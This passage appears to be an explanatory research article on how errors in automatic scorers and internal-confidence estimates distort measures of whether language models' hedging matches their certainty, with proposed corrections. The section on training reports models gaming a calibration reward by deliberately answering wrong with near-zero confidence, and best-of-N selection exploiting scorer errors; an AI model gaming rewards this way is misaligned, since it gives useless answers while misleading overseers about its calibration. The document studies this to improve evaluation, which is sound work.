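The scorer's error adds to model A's overconfidence in Japanese and cancels most of model B's excessive hedging. Reporting results by language would reveal a problem only if there were also human ratings for the Japanese answers.

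Belief leakage, where a judge rates claims as sounding more confident when it thinks they are true, can make a model look faithful when it isn't. If a model states every answer equally firmly, such a judge would still rate its correct answers slightly higher than its wrong ones. Models also tend to repeat their correct answers more consistently, so these answers have higher internal confidence. The model's expressed confidence would then falsely appear to rise with its internal confidence.

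### Weakened correlations

Some studies report the correlation between expressed and internal confidence instead of the average gap, or report both. A correlation isn't affected if a scorer pulls all scores towards the middle, but random error makes it weaker. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of expressed confidence × reliability of internal confidence)

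With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, a study would find about 0.45.

A researcher who has human ratings for some of the texts can estimate the correlation that readers' ratings would have shown. If the scorer's errors are unrelated to internal confidence, this is the observed correlation divided by the scorer's correlation with the readers. In the survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, the scorer's ratings had a correlation of 0.054 with GPT-4's internal certainty and 0.593 with the readers' ratings. The correction gives 0.054 / 0.593, or about 0.09. (The text of the paper gives slightly different figures, 0.064 and 0.55, which lead to 0.12.)

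Independent scorer error can't explain why the scores correlated so weakly with the model's certainty. To reduce a correlation of 0.5 to the observed 0.054, the scorer would have had to correlate with readers at only about 0.11. Readers' own ratings also correlated with the model's certainty at just 0.145.

The correction can't undo the effect of the rewritten explanations, though. For the unaltered explanations alone, the correlations were 0.140 with certainty and 0.400 with readers, which gives a corrected value of 0.35. But there were only about 80 of these explanations, so the margin of error on the 0.140 runs from about −0.08 to 0.35. Dividing by 0.400 widens the range to between −0.20 and 0.87.

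In a larger comparison without rewritten versions, the scorer's correlation with certainty was 0.3. Dividing this by 0.400 gives 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.194 between readers' ratings and certainty for the unaltered explanations. The scorer's errors may be related to the model's certainty after all. If an explanation says the evidence is thin, the scorer might lower its score more than readers do, and the model might also be less certain of its verdict. Dividing would then exaggerate the link. The data are better evidence against a strong match between tone and certainty than against a moderate one.

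### Errors in internal confidence

Measures of internal confidence have errors too. Yona and colleagues estimated how sure a model was from the agreement among its repeated answers, using an automatic judge to detect contradictions. They also labelled 100 examples by hand, and the correlation with the automatic scores was 0.97. This shows that the judge could tell when two answers contradicted each other, but not that agreement is a good measure of how sure a model is.

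Repeating a question only 20 times also adds random error. If a model would give a compatible answer half the time in the long run, an estimate of its internal confidence from 20 answers will typically be off by about 0.09. Averaged over all levels of confidence, this error alone would lower a perfectly faithful model's score from 1 to about 0.93, or to about 0.90 with ten repetitions. The error from 20 repetitions and the random scorer error from the table above would together lower the score to about 0.86.

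*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, by Gani and colleagues, compares three ways to estimate internal confidence at each step of a model's reasoning:

- One combines the probabilities of the words in a step with the model's hidden states, and carries over some of the confidence from earlier steps.
- Another looks at how far the most likely next words stand out from the alternatives. The result has no upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap it at 1.
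- For the third, the model restarts from the same point ten times, and a small language model checks how many of the continuations are consistent with the original step.

The table shows the average confidence for two reasoning models, one on competition mathematics (AIME) and one on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a difficult general test.

| Model and test | Expressed | Hidden states | Next-word probabilities | Repeated continuations |
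|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B sounds too confident on AIME according to two estimators and too cautious according to a third, which is based on next-word probabilities. The third result depends on dividing by 8, a number the researchers chose after looking at the typical range of values. Dividing by 10 instead would lower that estimate from 0.909 to about 0.73, ignoring the cap, and the model would look overconfident on all three.

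Which model scores as more faithful also depends on the estimator. DeepSeek-R1-8B has a higher average cMFG* than QwQ-32B when the estimator uses hidden states (0.771 against 0.734) or next-word probabilities (0.784 against 0.759), but a lower one when it uses repeated continuations (0.660 against 0.674).

Expressed confidence correlated most strongly with next-word probabilities. For whole reasoning traces, the correlation was 0.631, compared with 0.104 for repeated continuations. Gani and colleagues explain that next-word probabilities follow the surface form of the text. A phrase like "Wait, maybe" could sound doubtful to the judge and also make the next word harder to predict, whether or not the model doubts its answer. Choosing the estimator with the strongest correlation could therefore favor the one that shares the most errors with the judge.

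### Letting each model define its own markers

A model might use hedges consistently but in its own way. If a judge scores those hedges as a human reader would, it will find large gaps between the model's wording and its internal confidence, even though someone who knew the model's habits could learn a lot from that wording. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan tested this possibility with 13 models on 11 datasets in May 2026. They set each marker's value to the model's average internal confidence when using it.

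Markers kept roughly the same meaning within a dataset, but less so across datasets. Liu and Cohan used a marker's average to predict the model's internal confidence in new sentences. The typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 for sentences from the same dataset, depending on the model, and rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 on other datasets. What a model means by "perhaps" in trivia answers is therefore a less reliable guide to what it means in answers about science.

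They also found that the values for different markers were close together, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between 0.08 and 0.29. However, human readings of affirmative phrases have a similar spread. In the University of Illinois survey, the average ratings for the nine phrases from "about even" to "almost certain" have a coefficient of about 0.17, and ten of the 13 models matched or exceeded that. The two Gemini 3 models, at 0.08, separated their markers much less.

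The order of the markers is stronger evidence. For most models, it seemed fairly stable across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 or more. But the list included plain sentences, which count as a separate marker and usually have high internal confidence. The table shows Liu and Cohan's results without plain sentences.

| Model | Rank correlation with plain sentences | Without plain sentences |
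|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Most of these models distinguish between hedging and not hedging more reliably than between one hedge and another. Some of the instability may be random error, because a marker needed only ten appearances to be included. If the model's internal confidence in those ten sentences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the average would have a standard error of about 0.09, enough to reverse the order of markers with similar values. Random error probably doesn't fully explain a drop from 0.88 to 0.27. So poor faithfulness scores don't come only from judges applying human meanings to a model's hedges.

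### Training a model to score well

A scorer's errors matter more once developers train a model to get a better score, because the model can raise its score by exploiting them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this problem for best-of-N, a method that generates several answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. If the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, picking the top score favours answers that the reward model overrates.

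The same could happen with hedging. Suppose a developer wants an answer to express a confidence of 0.5 and generates 16 versions, all of which sound like 0.7 to readers. If the scorer's random error has a standard deviation of 0.15, one of the 16 will usually score very close to 0.5. If the developer keeps that version, the measured gap between intended and expressed confidence almost vanishes, but the real gap is still 0.2. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes subtracting a penalty from the score when the reward model's estimate is less certain.

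Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models can exploit badly designed rewards for numerical confidence. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that get higher rewards. Suppose the reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its best honest option is to state 0.3, which gives an average reward of −0.21. But it can get a reward close to 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence near 0, which makes its confidence perfectly calibrated but its answer useless.

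Adding a bonus of 1 for each right answer removes this incentive. The honest attempt now scores 0.09 on average, while the deliberate error still scores about 0. Tan and colleagues report that models trained on practical datasets exploited rewards with this kind of flaw on some questions, but did not exploit rewards designed to prevent it.

A model that always repeats the same wrong answer in firm language is perfectly faithful, so a model can score well on faithfulness without being accurate. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues guard against this when they train models to write a confidence score from 0 to 1 after each sentence. Most of the reward depends on how close the scores are to the model's internal confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers. Smaller parts depend on whether the answer is correct, whether the confidence matches correctness, and whether the format is right.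 In a preliminary experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reward for correct answers lowered accuracy from 39% to 27%. This shows how much accuracy can suffer without that reward, but it doesn't prove that the model was exploiting the faithfulness reward.

They also have the model predict how faithful its own numbers are, and give extra weight to faithful answers when the prediction is accurate. After training, average cMFG* was 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, with no loss of accuracy. Neither the reward nor these scores used a judge of hedging, so the models can't have learned to fool one. But training and testing used the same kind of consistency check, so any weakness in it would affect both.

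The next stage is the first to use a judge. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite replaces the numbers with hedges, then scores how confident the rewritten answers sound. If it inserts "likely" to express 0.9 and later scores "likely" as 0.9, the measured gap is zero, even if people take the word to mean 0.7. A fixed list that matches hedges to confidence levels should limit this problem. The scores after rewriting were 0.82 and 0.83, but the human evaluation asked whether the hedges were varied, natural, helpful and suitable, not how confident the answers sounded.

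The size of Llama's improvement is also uncertain. The paper labels Llama's scores on the ten datasets before training as cMFG*, but they are identical to the best-prompt scores in *MetaFaith*, which are ordinary cMFG and average 0.60. The improvement is still large, since ordinary cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.82.

### Correcting for the errors

The most useful step is to have people rate a random sample of the study's own answers, because the scorer's errors may be different on another dataset's models, topics and languages. With 200 rated answers, a researcher can calculate faithfulness from the scorer's ratings and again from the human ratings, then use the difference to correct the result for the full set.

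For example, suppose faithfulness is 0.80 on 2,000 answers with the automatic scorer. On the 200 answers that readers rated, it is 0.81 with the scorer and 0.87 with the readers' ratings. Adding the difference of 0.06 gives a corrected estimate of 0.86. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.12 across answers, the correction has a margin of error of about 0.017. The total margin is then about 0.02, compared with 0.01 from the variation among the 2,000 answers alone. A reported lead of 0.015 over another model would look real with the narrower margin but not with the wider one.

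The sample should include enough answers from each model and language to calculate separate corrections. One correction for all of them would not have changed the ranking in the English and Japanese example.

Human ratings also contain random error, so even the corrected faithfulness will be a little too low for a very faithful model. Researchers can remove this error by working with the squared gap between expressed and internal confidence. They split the raters of each answer into two groups and the repeated answers into two sets, which gives two separate estimates of the gap. Multiplying the two estimates and averaging over many answers gives the true average squared gap, as long as the errors in the two estimates are independent. For a perfectly faithful model, positive and negative products cancel out, so the result is close to zero. The method doesn't remove errors that both groups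 of raters share.

Repeating the analysis with several scorers and several measures of internal confidence shows which conclusions depend on the choice of scorer or measure. Three of each would give nine results. If the same model ranks first in all nine, the finding is much more reliable than one based on a single score, though the scorers could still share an error such as belief leakage.

Every faithfulness score also needs a baseline for the same model and questions. One way to get it is to shuffle the expressed confidence scores among the answers and recalculate. If a model scores 0.76 before shuffling and 0.74 after, almost all of its score comes from sounding about as confident as it is on average, and very little from hedging the answers it is less sure of. If shuffling instead lowers the score to 0.60, the model's wording carries information about which answers it is less sure of.
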